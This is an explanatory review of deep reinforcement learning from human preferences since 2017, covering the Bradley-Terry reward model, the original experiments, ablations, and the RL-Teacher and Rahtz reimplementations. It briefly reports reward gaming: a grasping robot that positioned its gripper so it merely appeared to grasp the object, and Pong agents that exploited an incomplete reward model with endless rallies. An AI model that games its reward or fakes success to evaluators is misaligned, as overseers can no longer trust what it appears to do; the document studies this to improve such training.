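# Reproductions and benchmarks of deep preference-based reinforcement learning since 2017

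## How an agent learns from comparisons, and what a reproduction can test

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in a game or simulated world, using judgments about which of two pieces of its behavior is better instead of a programmed score. Researchers had tried the idea on small problems for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots with deep neural networks. Other groups have since rebuilt that method, modified it and measured newer methods against it. Interpreting their results requires knowing how the method works and what each experiment could test.

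In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent works in time steps. At each step it receives an observation (the pixels of a game screen, say, or the joint angles of a robot), picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that sets the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

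$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. This takes a lot of experience, possibly millions of samples for one video game, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019).

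All of this assumes that somebody has written the reward function, which is hard for many tasks. In Christiano and colleagues' example of a robot that scrambles an egg, the designer would have to define "well scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings. An agent that maximizes a rough approximation of that definition will often do something the designer did not want. Although a person can recognize a good attempt on sight, nobody can rate every step of thousands of hours of practice. Instead, people judge a small sample of the behavior, under 1% of it in the 2017 experiments, and a model trained to predict their judgments rates the rest.

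### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first process, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to raise the sum of its rewards. These rewards come only from the reward model, a separate neural network that outputs a reward for each time step. In the second process, the program cuts clips of one to two seconds, called segments, from the agent's behavior and sends them in pairs to a person. Each such request is called a query. The person picks the better segment or calls the two equally good, and the program stores the answer as a label. If the person cannot compare the two, the program drops the pair. In the third process, the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

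The loop has to repeat because an untrained agent moves mostly at random, and labels on those movements give the reward model very little information about running. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no earlier label covers, and new queries provide labels for them.

The program also has to choose which pairs to ask a person to compare. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and requested new labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, a rule known as ensemble disagreement. They call this a crude approximation of the ideal, which is to choose the pair whose label would improve the agent most.

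### From comparisons to a reward

A label only says which segment won, while the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons that also resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Add up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each segment to get two sums, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is then

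$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

or, put differently, the log-odds of preferring segment 1 equal $S_1 - S_2$. The sums carry no discount, which amounts to assuming that the person does not care when in the clip the good part happens.

The reward model trains by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labeled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

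The label is the pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$: $(1,0)$ if segment 1 won, $(0,1)$ if segment 2 won, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 over segment 1 and 1 over segment 2. Then $P(1 \succ 2) = e^3/(e^3 + e^1) \approx 0.88$. If the person preferred segment 1, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$, and training hardly changes the model. If the person preferred segment 2, the loss is $-\log 0.12 \approx 2.13$, and the correction to the gap between the sums is about seven times as strong. In that case, training lowers the predicted rewards along segment 1 and raises them along segment 2. No single label identifies which moment in a segment was good, so the model can learn this only from many overlapping comparisons.

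Only the difference between the sums enters this formula, so sums of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88, and the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model's outputs to zero mean and a constant spread before passing them to the agent. This step matters to anyone rebuilding the method because deep reinforcement learning can be very sensitive to the size of its rewards. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, multiplied a task's rewards by various constants and found that one widely used algorithm, DDPG, failed to learn to make a simulated "half-cheetah" run when the constant fell below 0.01.

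The formula also implies that mistakes become very rare as the gap between two segments grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example above, this lowers the prediction from 0.88 to 0.84 and the loss on the disagreeing label from 2.13 to 1.85, so a single mistaken label does less damage.

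### A reward that keeps moving

The reward model is refitted throughout training, so the same action in the same situation can receive a reward of 0.8 at one point and −0.2 later. How much trouble this causes depends on how the agent uses its experience.

On-policy algorithms learn only from the current agent's experience and then discard it, so each update uses rewards from a recent version of the reward model. Off-policy algorithms also learn from older experience, which they keep in a replay buffer. Each stored step keeps the reward the model gave it at the time, so after the model changes, the agent learns from a mixture of current and outdated rewards. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that their off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, needs less experience because it reuses old experience, but that this reuse also means it is not robust to a changing reward. Their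 remedy was to recompute the stored rewards every time the model changed.

For this reason, Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, using A2C for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. TRPO relies on limiting how far the policy can move in one update to keep the agent exploring. That may not be enough when the reward shifts, so they still had to retune the setting that encourages random actions. On-policy learning also needs far more experience than off-policy learning.

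### Test beds and oracle labels

Most of the experiments use one of four collections of tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment runs old Atari games such as Pong and Breakout, which the agent in the 2017 work played from the screen image. OpenAI Gym uses the MuJoCo physics simulator for robot tasks such as hopping on one leg or running. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar locomotion tasks, including a walker and a four-legged robot. Meta-world gives the agent a robot arm that must press a button or sweep an object into place, and researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds.

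All of these tasks come with a programmed reward. In a preference experiment, researchers hide this reward from the agent and keep it for scoring, and they call it the ground-truth reward. A program can also use it to label comparisons without a person, by summing the reward over each of two segments and choosing the segment with the higher sum. These labels are called oracle labels, although many papers call them synthetic labels or labels from a scripted teacher.

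Versions of this rule differ in how they handle ties. In games where points are sparse, both segments often earn nothing, and the 2017 oracle then declared a tie. The basic oracle in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) never declares a tie and always prefers the segment on the same side when the two are exactly equal. This should hardly matter on the *B-Pref* tasks, which give some reward at nearly every step, but on a sparse Atari game it would give the reward model many meaningless preferences.

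Researchers use oracle labels mainly because people are slow. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds for an average query. At four seconds each, 1,400 queries take about an hour and a half, which is manageable for one agent. Ten runs on each of four tasks would take more than 60 hours, and because the queries come from the agent as it learns, someone has to be available while it trains. An oracle answers immediately and for free. It also makes success easier to measure, because an agent trained on labels based on the ground-truth reward should score well on that reward. Researchers can't check an agent trained on a person's labels this way, because the person may not have a reward function and, if they do, nobody has access to it.

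The convenience has a price. The same function issues the labels and grades the result, so an oracle experiment tests whether the method can recover a reward from comparisons that are consistent with it. Whether people's comparisons are like that is a separate matter. An oracle never gets tired, never misreads a confusing clip, and can separate two segments whose sums differ in the fifth decimal place. (Some later work uses programs that make deliberate errors.)

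### Rerunning, rewriting, and moving to new ground

Researchers who say they "reproduced" a result may have done quite different things, so it is safer here to say plainly what each team did. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) follows the Association for Computing Machinery, which uses "reproducibility" when a different team gets the result with the original code and data, and "replicability" when that team uses its own. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) used "independent reproducibility" for writing one's own code.

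Rerunning the released code can show only that it produces the published numbers, and any error in the code is repeated. Even an exact match with a published curve may show little more than that the software is deterministic. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a simulation framework, reports that training an agent five times with the same seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness, gave five coincident learning curves, while five different seeds gave widely spread ones.

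A second team can rerun an entire preference-learning experiment if the labels came from an oracle, but not if they came from people, even when the first team releases all its data. The released labels apply to segments that the original agent produced. A new agent will behave differently and prompt new queries, which someone new may have to answer.

Reimplementing a method from the paper alone tests whether the paper includes what makes the method work. Raff tried this with 255 machine learning papers, without looking at the authors' code, and counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm roughly three quarters of its claims. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Papers that specified their settings were reproduced more often, but the availability of code made no significant difference. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for stronger verifiability in machine learning research, cites an 85%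 success rate from the same study for papers whose original authors helped. Selection may explain some of the gap, since authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, but the gap also fits the idea that papers omit much of the knowledge needed to reproduce them.

A successful reimplementation is strong evidence for the original claim, but a failed one is much harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, the paper may omit a detail, or the new code may have a bug. This ambiguity is severe in deep reinforcement learning. Henderson and colleagues ran three existing implementations of TRPO, the algorithm behind the 2017 robot results, on the half-cheetah task with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. Anyone who rebuilds the preference method on such an algorithm faces this variation regardless of how they implement the preference part. Using a newer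 algorithm adds to the uncertainty, as when the PEBBLE group rebuilt the 2017 method on PPO, a successor to TRPO. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites earlier work that traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to code-level details.

Testing the method on new tasks or with new labelers supports the broadest claim, that it works beyond the conditions its inventors picked. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, rank such tests above reruns and rewrites, and argue that when checks conflict, the more demanding one should generally take precedence. That seems right when the demanding check succeeds, but the ranking is less helpful when it fails. A method that learns to play Pong but not to control a robot arm may still have done everything its authors claimed for Pong, and if the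 labelers and the task changed at once, nobody can tell which change mattered.

### Why one run is not enough

Any of these checks can give the wrong result by chance. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on the half-cheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.0016$). If one group had been labeled "our method" and the other "baseline", the difference would have looked like an improvement.

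Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty in results, but slowly. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, the average uncertainty interval across tasks narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The ranking of the methods was still unclear with three seeds. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, so the number of seeds needed depends on the task.

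Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see how far off published scores could be. They estimated that median scores need 50 to 100 runs, which is too many for most research budgets, while studies usually use three to ten. They recommend reporting an interval instead of a single figure, and using the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

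Preference-based training adds sources of randomness to reinforcement learning. The reward model starts from random weights, and an early difference in behavior changes which queries are sent for labeling, which changes the labels and then the reward. When people provide the labels, results can also depend on who happened to be labeling that day. Yet runs with human labels are the most expensive to repeat. Christiano and colleagues averaged their oracle curves over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but each of their human-label curves is a single run.

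## What the 2017 paper claimed and how it was measured

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents toward goals that a person can recognize but perhaps not demonstrate. Non-experts should be able to do the teaching, the method should cope with large problems, and it should take up little of anyone's time. Their experiments support several narrower claims, which other groups could later test:

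1. A few hundred labels on robot tasks, or a few thousand on Atari games, let an agent learn most of the tasks without access to the reward. On many of them it does about as well as an agent that has the reward.
2. Labels from people are usually only slightly less useful than oracle labels.
3. With about an hour of labeling, a person can teach an agent a behavior for which nobody has a reward function.
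4. People have to keep labeling while the agent trains, because labels from the start of training alone can produce strange behavior.
5. A comparison of two short clips is worth more to the reward model than a comparison of two single frames. On robot tasks, comparisons also work better than numerical scores.

### The recipe

The researchers took existing learning algorithms and kept the usual settings wherever they could, apart from TRPO's entropy bonus, the setting that encourages random actions. The robot and Atari versions share the same training loop but differ in most of their numbers:

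| Setting | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | TRPO | A2C, 16 parallel workers |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for Swimmer) | 0.01 |
| Reward model's input | observation and action | last four frames, 84×84 pixels each |
| Reward model | two layers of 64 units | four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |
| Segment length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
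| Standard deviation of the normalized reward | 1 | 0.05 |
| Labels on an untrained agent's behavior | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Labeling rate after $T$ frames, proportional to | $2\text{M}/(T+2\text{M})$ | $5\text{M}/(T+5\text{M})$ |

Each agent has three reward models, each trained on its own sample of the labels. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. The program normalizes each model's output separately before averaging the three, so that a model with large outputs doesn't dominate. It also holds back a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, to check each model's predictions. Drawing with replacement leaves out the same share on average, so presumably each model's leftover labels served as its validation set.

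A neural network can easily memorize so few labels. The main defense is L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. During training, the program adjusts the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A higher ratio is a sign of memorizing, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong. The Atari models also use batch normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

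The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and selects those with the most disagreement. The conference version of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" specifies that the candidates come from the agent's latest experience.

Labeling slows as training goes on. By the formulas in the table, the rate on robot tasks halves after 2 million frames and falls to a quarter of its initial value after 6 million. The early labels give the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones cover situations that the agent hasn't reached before. On Atari, the reward model also trains for 200 passes over the initial labels before the agent starts learning, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model might learn a bad policy and never unlearn it. After that, the model keeps only the most recent 3,000 labels, so in a run with 5,500 labels it has discarded the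 oldest 2,500 by the end.

The last ingredient is the 10% allowance for random answers. It changes $P$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers segment 1, to

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

because a person answering at random picks segment 1 half the time. The prediction can then never leave the range from 0.05 to 0.95, and no single label can contribute more than $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Under the plain formula, the loss from one confidently wrong prediction has no upper limit. The 10% is an assumption and not an estimate from the contractors' answers. The paper describes a single method for both kinds of label, so the oracle runs presumably included the same allowance, although an oracle never answers at random.

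Early reimplementers left several of these parts out.

### The tasks were not the standard ones

Christiano and colleagues altered the usual Gym and Atari tasks so they would not reveal information about the goal, and they describe the changes only in an appendix. Running their method on the unaltered tasks is therefore a different experiment.

The most important alteration concerns how episodes end. In several standard robot tasks, the episode stops when the robot falls over. If the agent's rewards are mostly positive, falling cuts off future reward, so the agent can learn to stay upright without any labels about falling. But comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so a reward model may instead assign negative values to ordinary behavior, in which case the agent does best by ending the episode quickly.

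Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a grid world where the agent loses one point at every step until it reaches the goal. If the agent gains one point at every step instead, the preference probabilities stay the same, but the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. They suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers so often make all episodes the same length.

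The 2017 team removed variable-length episodes. On the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty like any other part of the reward. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over. For oracle runs on every game except Pong, the team replaced the episode's end with a penalty, so the oracle labeled by a reward slightly different from the game's score.

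They also covered the score display with a black rectangle in all seven games, since a network that takes pixels as input could learn to read the score. They hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro as well. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, likewise hid both the score and the episode endings.

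The team also removed Gym's penalty for large joint torques from the robot tasks, because people can't see torque in a video. If a reproduction keeps the penalty, the oracle will sometimes prefer a segment for a reason that no human labeler could detect, and the returns will not be comparable with those in the paper.

Some details in the appendix are unclear. It describes an agent that gets no signal when it loses a life, but lists "life loss ending an episode" among the standard Atari settings. It also lists $\alpha = 0.99$ for the Adam optimizer right after a learning rate of 0.0007, although $\alpha$ is the usual symbol for Adam's learning rate.

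### What the contractors were told

The contractors received a short guide to each task. In the one-sentence guide for the half-cheetah, the goal was for the robot to move to the right as fast as possible. This is almost the same as the programmed reward with the torque penalty removed. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to judge clips first by movement to the right and then use the height of the robot's center to break ties. For Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, they were to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a middling distance throughout to one in which it was near the target for part of the clip and far away for the rest.

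Before labeling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, since a short clip of an unfamiliar game is hard to follow. Their instructions listed good and bad events, such as shooting enemy ships (good) and getting shot (very bad). Contractors were also asked to answer "can't tell" as rarely as possible.

Under both sets of instructions, contractors were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only what they saw in each clip. For Atari, they were also to ignore how the agent got into its situation and whether one agent had more lives or was on a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip started, they were to treat the clip as average play.

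These rules fit the reward model's central assumption, that a preference depends only on the rewards inside the two segments. Without these rules, people may judge differently. A conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper suspected that human preferences depend less on reward than on something like value, meaning the reward that can be expected later from a situation. For example, a player with three lives left has better prospects than a player with one, even if both do equally well for the next 1.7 seconds. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to ignore this kind of difference, which may be one reason their labels worked nearly as well as an oracle's. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, later found that training people, or in some settings just rewording the question, brings their choices closer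 to the preference model that the algorithm assumes.

Labelers can also judge only what the camera shows them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the labelers judge depth.

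### Robot results

The eight robot tasks were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher and two pole-balancing tasks, Pendulum and Double-pendulum. On each task, the team trained one agent with 700 human labels. They compared it with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels, and with agents trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

With 700 labels, the preference-trained agents nearly matched the average performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, but their training was less stable and varied more.

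With 1,400 oracle labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd because the oracle computes its labels from that reward and discards most of the information. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped because it gives credit for any behavior that usually leads to high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

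The conference version of the paper also offers two more mundane explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the use of entropy regularization. If either is right, ordinary reinforcement learning with the same adjustments might have done as well. The scale explanation is plausible because Henderson and colleagues found that reward scale can strongly affect learning. The paper's experiments don't separate these possibilities, so the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better than programmed ones. It is still good evidence that 1,400 consistent comparisons contain enough information to learn these tasks.

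On every task except Ant, human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient. At the lower end, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 oracle labels. On Ant, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better than oracle labels. The researchers credit the instructions, which told contractors to prefer an upright robot above all else. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful.

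Each human result comes from a single run, so "half as efficient" is at best a rough estimate. An author, rather than a non-expert, labeled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, which leaves six robot tasks that test the claim that people unfamiliar with the method can teach the agent. The researchers attribute irregular progress on one of the six, Hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule.

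### Atari results

The seven Atari games were harder, and the human-labeled agents trained on 5,500 labels each. The sentence introducing these results gives the oracle runs 350, 700 or 1,400 labels, but those numbers seem to be left over from the robot experiments, because the discussion that follows refers to 3,300 oracle labels and the ablations use 5,500.

Even with oracle labels, results varied from game to game. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent eventually came close to that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning but still improved a good deal, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

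On most games, human labels performed about as well as the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse. They often performed about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels, which would make 5,500 human labels equivalent to about 3,300 from the oracle. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to contractors' mistakes, disagreement between contractors labeling the same run, or their uneven pace, which concentrates labels around whatever the agent was doing at the time. The uneven pace has nothing to do with human judgment, so an oracle that answered in the same irregular bursts might lose some of its advantage too, but the team didn't test this.

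On two games human labels gave clearly different results from the oracle's:

- **Qbert.** The agent hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks. With human labels it never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of this game are confusing.
- **Enduro.** The agent has to overtake other cars, which it hardly ever manages by acting at random. An agent with the true reward therefore learns little, and so does one with oracle labels. People, however, tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and the human-labeled agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same type of algorithm. It reached about the level of DQN, a different algorithm.

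Both outcomes come from single runs, but the Enduro result is easier to trust because its mechanism is clear and the obstacle is well understood. The failure on Qbert could be due to confusing clips, careless labeling or an unlucky seed.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work, is blunter about the failures than the paper. It says that the system did not work at all in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout". This is hard to reconcile with the Breakout scores of 20 and 50 in the paper, unless the summary was referring to the runs with human labels.

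The numbers support the claim that people reviewed less than 1% of the agent's behavior. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25 and that five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They argued that, with the two costs already so close, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

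### Behaviors without a reward function

All the tasks so far already had a reward, which made scoring possible but also meant that nobody needed human labels to solve them. To show what the method is for, the researchers taught agents three behaviors that had no programmed reward:

| Behavior | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | flips, lands upright and repeats, consistently |
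| Half-cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | the agent learned the behavior |
| Enduro car stays level with other cars | about 1,300 | nearly exact for much of the episode, but changes of background confuse the agent |

The backflipping agent practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI. For comparison with its backflip, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. That reward produced a backflip too, but they considered it much less elegant than the one learned from human preferences. They published the reward formula, so other groups can at least compare their own backflips with one trained on a known reward.

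The runs without a ground-truth reward, including the backflip, are the most striking part of the paper and the hardest to check. The authors provided the labels themselves, so these runs don't show whether labels from non-experts would work. There is also no return to report, so the evidence consists of videos and the authors' descriptions. A backflip is easy to recognize, so there is little reason to doubt that the agent learned one, but it is unknown how often the method would succeed if the runs were repeated.

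### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used oracle labels throughout: 700 per run on the robot tasks, averaged over five runs, and 5,500 on Atari, with three runs in nearly every case. A component that helps mainly against human error could therefore look useless. They did not remove the 10% allowance for random answers, although they introduce it as one of the modifications their ablations analyze.

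**Query selection and the ensemble.** On some tasks, a variant that chose queries at random did better than choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. Ibarz and colleagues also saw no improvement over random selection and dropped the ensemble-based rule. Another variant in the 2017 paper used one reward model instead of three. Disagreement can't be measured with a single model, so this variant also had to use random queries, and the effect of the ensemble can be isolated only by comparing it with the random-query variant.

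The researchers also trained reward models without the adaptive L2 penalty, leaving dropout as the only regularization against overfitting. They plot the resulting curves but do not discuss them.

When the team cut the segments to a single time step on the robot tasks, performance changed a great deal, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A longer clip gives the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People need a moment to understand any clip, so very short clips save them little time. Above a certain length, labeling time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true.

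In one variant, the oracle reported the total reward of each segment instead of comparing two segments, and the reward model learned to predict that total. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to fit. On Atari, the researchers clipped the rewards, so the model in effect only had to predict their sign, and neither method was consistently better. They used comparisons mainly because people find it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, which an experiment with an oracle can't test.

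In one experiment, the team collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

A likely explanation is that a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so clips of its play show many misses and hardly any winning shots. The reward model therefore learns that missing the ball is bad but learns very little about scoring. An endless rally avoids every event the model has learned to penalize. Leike and colleagues describe the general problem: as the agent keeps exploring, the reward model has to estimate the value of situations that no one has labeled, and when the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. If labeling were still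 under way, the long rallies would appear in new queries, and a labeler could rate them lower.

On Atari, the variant had 5,000 labels and the full method had 5,500, but that 10% difference is unlikely to explain such behavior. Ibarz and colleagues later found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they, too, had stopped the feedback.

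## The first open reimplementations

Less than two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a package that let anyone train a simulated robot by clicking on the better of two clips. The package, announced on August 3, 2017, in *Gathering human feedback*, mainly made the method easier to use. In 2018 Matthew Rahtz, who was not one of the paper's authors, published his own version, written as a side project. It tested whether an outsider could get the method to work from the published description.

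### RL-Teacher

The package has three parts: a reward model that plugs into any agent, example agents that learn with TRPO or PPO, and a web page where a person compares clips. OpenAI says it has fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, excluding the agents.

The guide to *rl-teacher* has new users train an agent first on the programmed reward, then on oracle labels, and finally on their own labels. This order helps with debugging because if the agent fails on the programmed reward, the fault lies in the simulator or the learning algorithm, not the preferences. In the guide's example with human labels, the user first compares 175 pairs of clips of a randomly moving robot arm. The program then fits the reward model to those labels, starts training the agent, and from then on asks for a new comparison every few seconds. The 175 labels are a quarter of 700, and Christiano and colleagues also collected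 a quarter of their labels before training on the robot tasks.

The developers describe RL-Teacher as the full system from the paper, but it differs in at least two respects. With oracle labels, its labeling rate decays exponentially as the number of labels approaches a total that the user sets in advance, while the 2017 rate falls much more slowly. If both rates halved over the first 2 million frames, then after 20 million frames RL-Teacher's would be at 0.1% of its initial value and the 2017 system's at 9%. An agent that reached new situations that late would get almost no labels on them, which is close to the condition that produced the endless Pong rallies.

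RL-Teacher also covers only the paper's robot tasks. Max Harms, who wrote substantial parts of the package, made a separate extension for Atari. It collects comparisons differently, sorting the clips into a single ranking with a red-black tree, a data structure that keeps items in order. Placing a new clip among 1,000 others takes roughly ten comparisons. This method depends on consistent answers, because one mistake early in the search can put a clip in the wrong part of the ranking.

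To show that the package works, the developers provide learning curves for Hopper with 1,400 oracle labels and videos of four tricks taught by people. A walker does ballet, a hopper does backflips, a cheetah tap-dances, and the Reacher arm does the opposite of its usual task. The cheetah learned with PPO, so the method doesn't depend on TRPO. The backflip repeats the paper's best-known result. However, the developers say they cherry-picked all the videos, and they don't report how many attempts failed.

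RL-Teacher was not an independent check of the paper. The open-source directory SourcePulse lists it as the work of Tom Brown, who co-wrote the paper, and the developers thank his co-authors Christiano and Dario Amodei for designing the system. Brown could have supplied from memory any details the paper left out, so the package's success doesn't show that the paper alone is enough to rebuild the method.

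### An outsider's version

Rahtz set himself three milestones and reached all of them. The first was to train an agent to move a dot to the center of a square, using oracle labels in a tiny environment he built. The second was to train an agent to play Pong, also with oracle labels. The third was to train an agent to stay level with the other cars in Enduro, using clips he labeled himself.

Rahtz's project covers very little of the original work. Of the fifteen tasks with a known reward that Christiano and colleagues used, Rahtz tried only Pong, which was one of the two Atari games on which their oracle-labeled agents did best. Enduro was one of their three behaviors without a reward function, and the moving dot was not in their paper. Rahtz tried no robot tasks and used no contractors. He also did not compare human and oracle labels on the same task, so his project does not test the claim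 that human labels are nearly as good as an oracle's.

The Enduro task was also easier than the original. The 2017 agent had trouble when the background changed, so Rahtz added a time limit that ended the game before the weather changed. He spent about an hour labeling 500 pairs from an untrained agent and another hour labeling while the agent learned. By the end, his labels covered nearly every position a car could have on the track, and he wondered whether the reward model had generalized or just memorized examples.

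Still, someone outside the two laboratories wrote the reward model, the labeling interface and the connections between them, and the agent learned what he wanted it to learn. He adapted OpenAI's public A2C code for the reinforcement learning algorithm, so only the preference part of his version is an independent rewrite. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he sensibly advises others to do the same, because someone who writes both parts can never be sure which one contains the bug.

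While watching the rewards his model predicted during a game of Pong, he also saw what looked like a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball. The game gives points only when a rally ends. His observation fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that learned rewards can work better than programmed ones by giving useful feedback earlier. But it is one person's impression of a graph, and he didn't test whether the extra reward helped.

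### What he left out

Rahtz reached his milestones without several parts of the original recipe. The documentation of a later version of his code, made at Berkeley, reproduces his list:

| Part of the method | 2017 paper | Rahtz |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | ensemble of three | one |
| Choice of queries | pairs with the most disagreement | random pairs |
| Labeling rate | falls during training | constant |
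| Regularization of the Atari reward model | adaptive L2, dropout, batch normalization | dropout only |
| Random answers | 10% allowance | none |

The case for dropping disagreement-based queries is fairly good. Rahtz's early experiments suggested that training succeeded more often with random pairs, and Christiano and colleagues had found the same on some of their tasks.

There is less evidence about the other omissions. Rahtz checked only whether an agent reached the goal, so he wouldn't have noticed if a missing part would have made learning faster or more reliable. A falling label rate, for example, spreads a limited number of labels over a long run, so it matters less in a short one. The Enduro agent trained for about an hour, compared with about a day for the paper's Atari agents.

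### What broke training

Rahtz spent the most time on bugs in normalization, a step that seems routine and consists of rescaling values to a standard range. After he finished the basic implementation, none of his training runs succeeded, and he needed a couple of months to find out why. Pixels from the game go to both the agent's policy network and the reward model, but Rahtz had normalized them only for the policy. He had also made a mistake in normalizing the predicted rewards.

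The reward model predicted preferences with good accuracy, so checking its accuracy did not reveal the problem. Accuracy measures only how often the model ranks a pair correctly, and dividing every predicted reward by 100 leaves every ranking unchanged. But the agent then learns from rewards so small that the entropy bonus can outweigh them. Christiano and colleagues scaled their Atari rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could keep the learning rate and entropy bonus that already worked with the real game rewards.

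Rahtz discovered the missing normalization almost by accident. Training went much better when he gave the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and he couldn't see why this should matter so much in such a simple environment. He then realized that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which made him suspect that the background's large pixel values were causing the problem.

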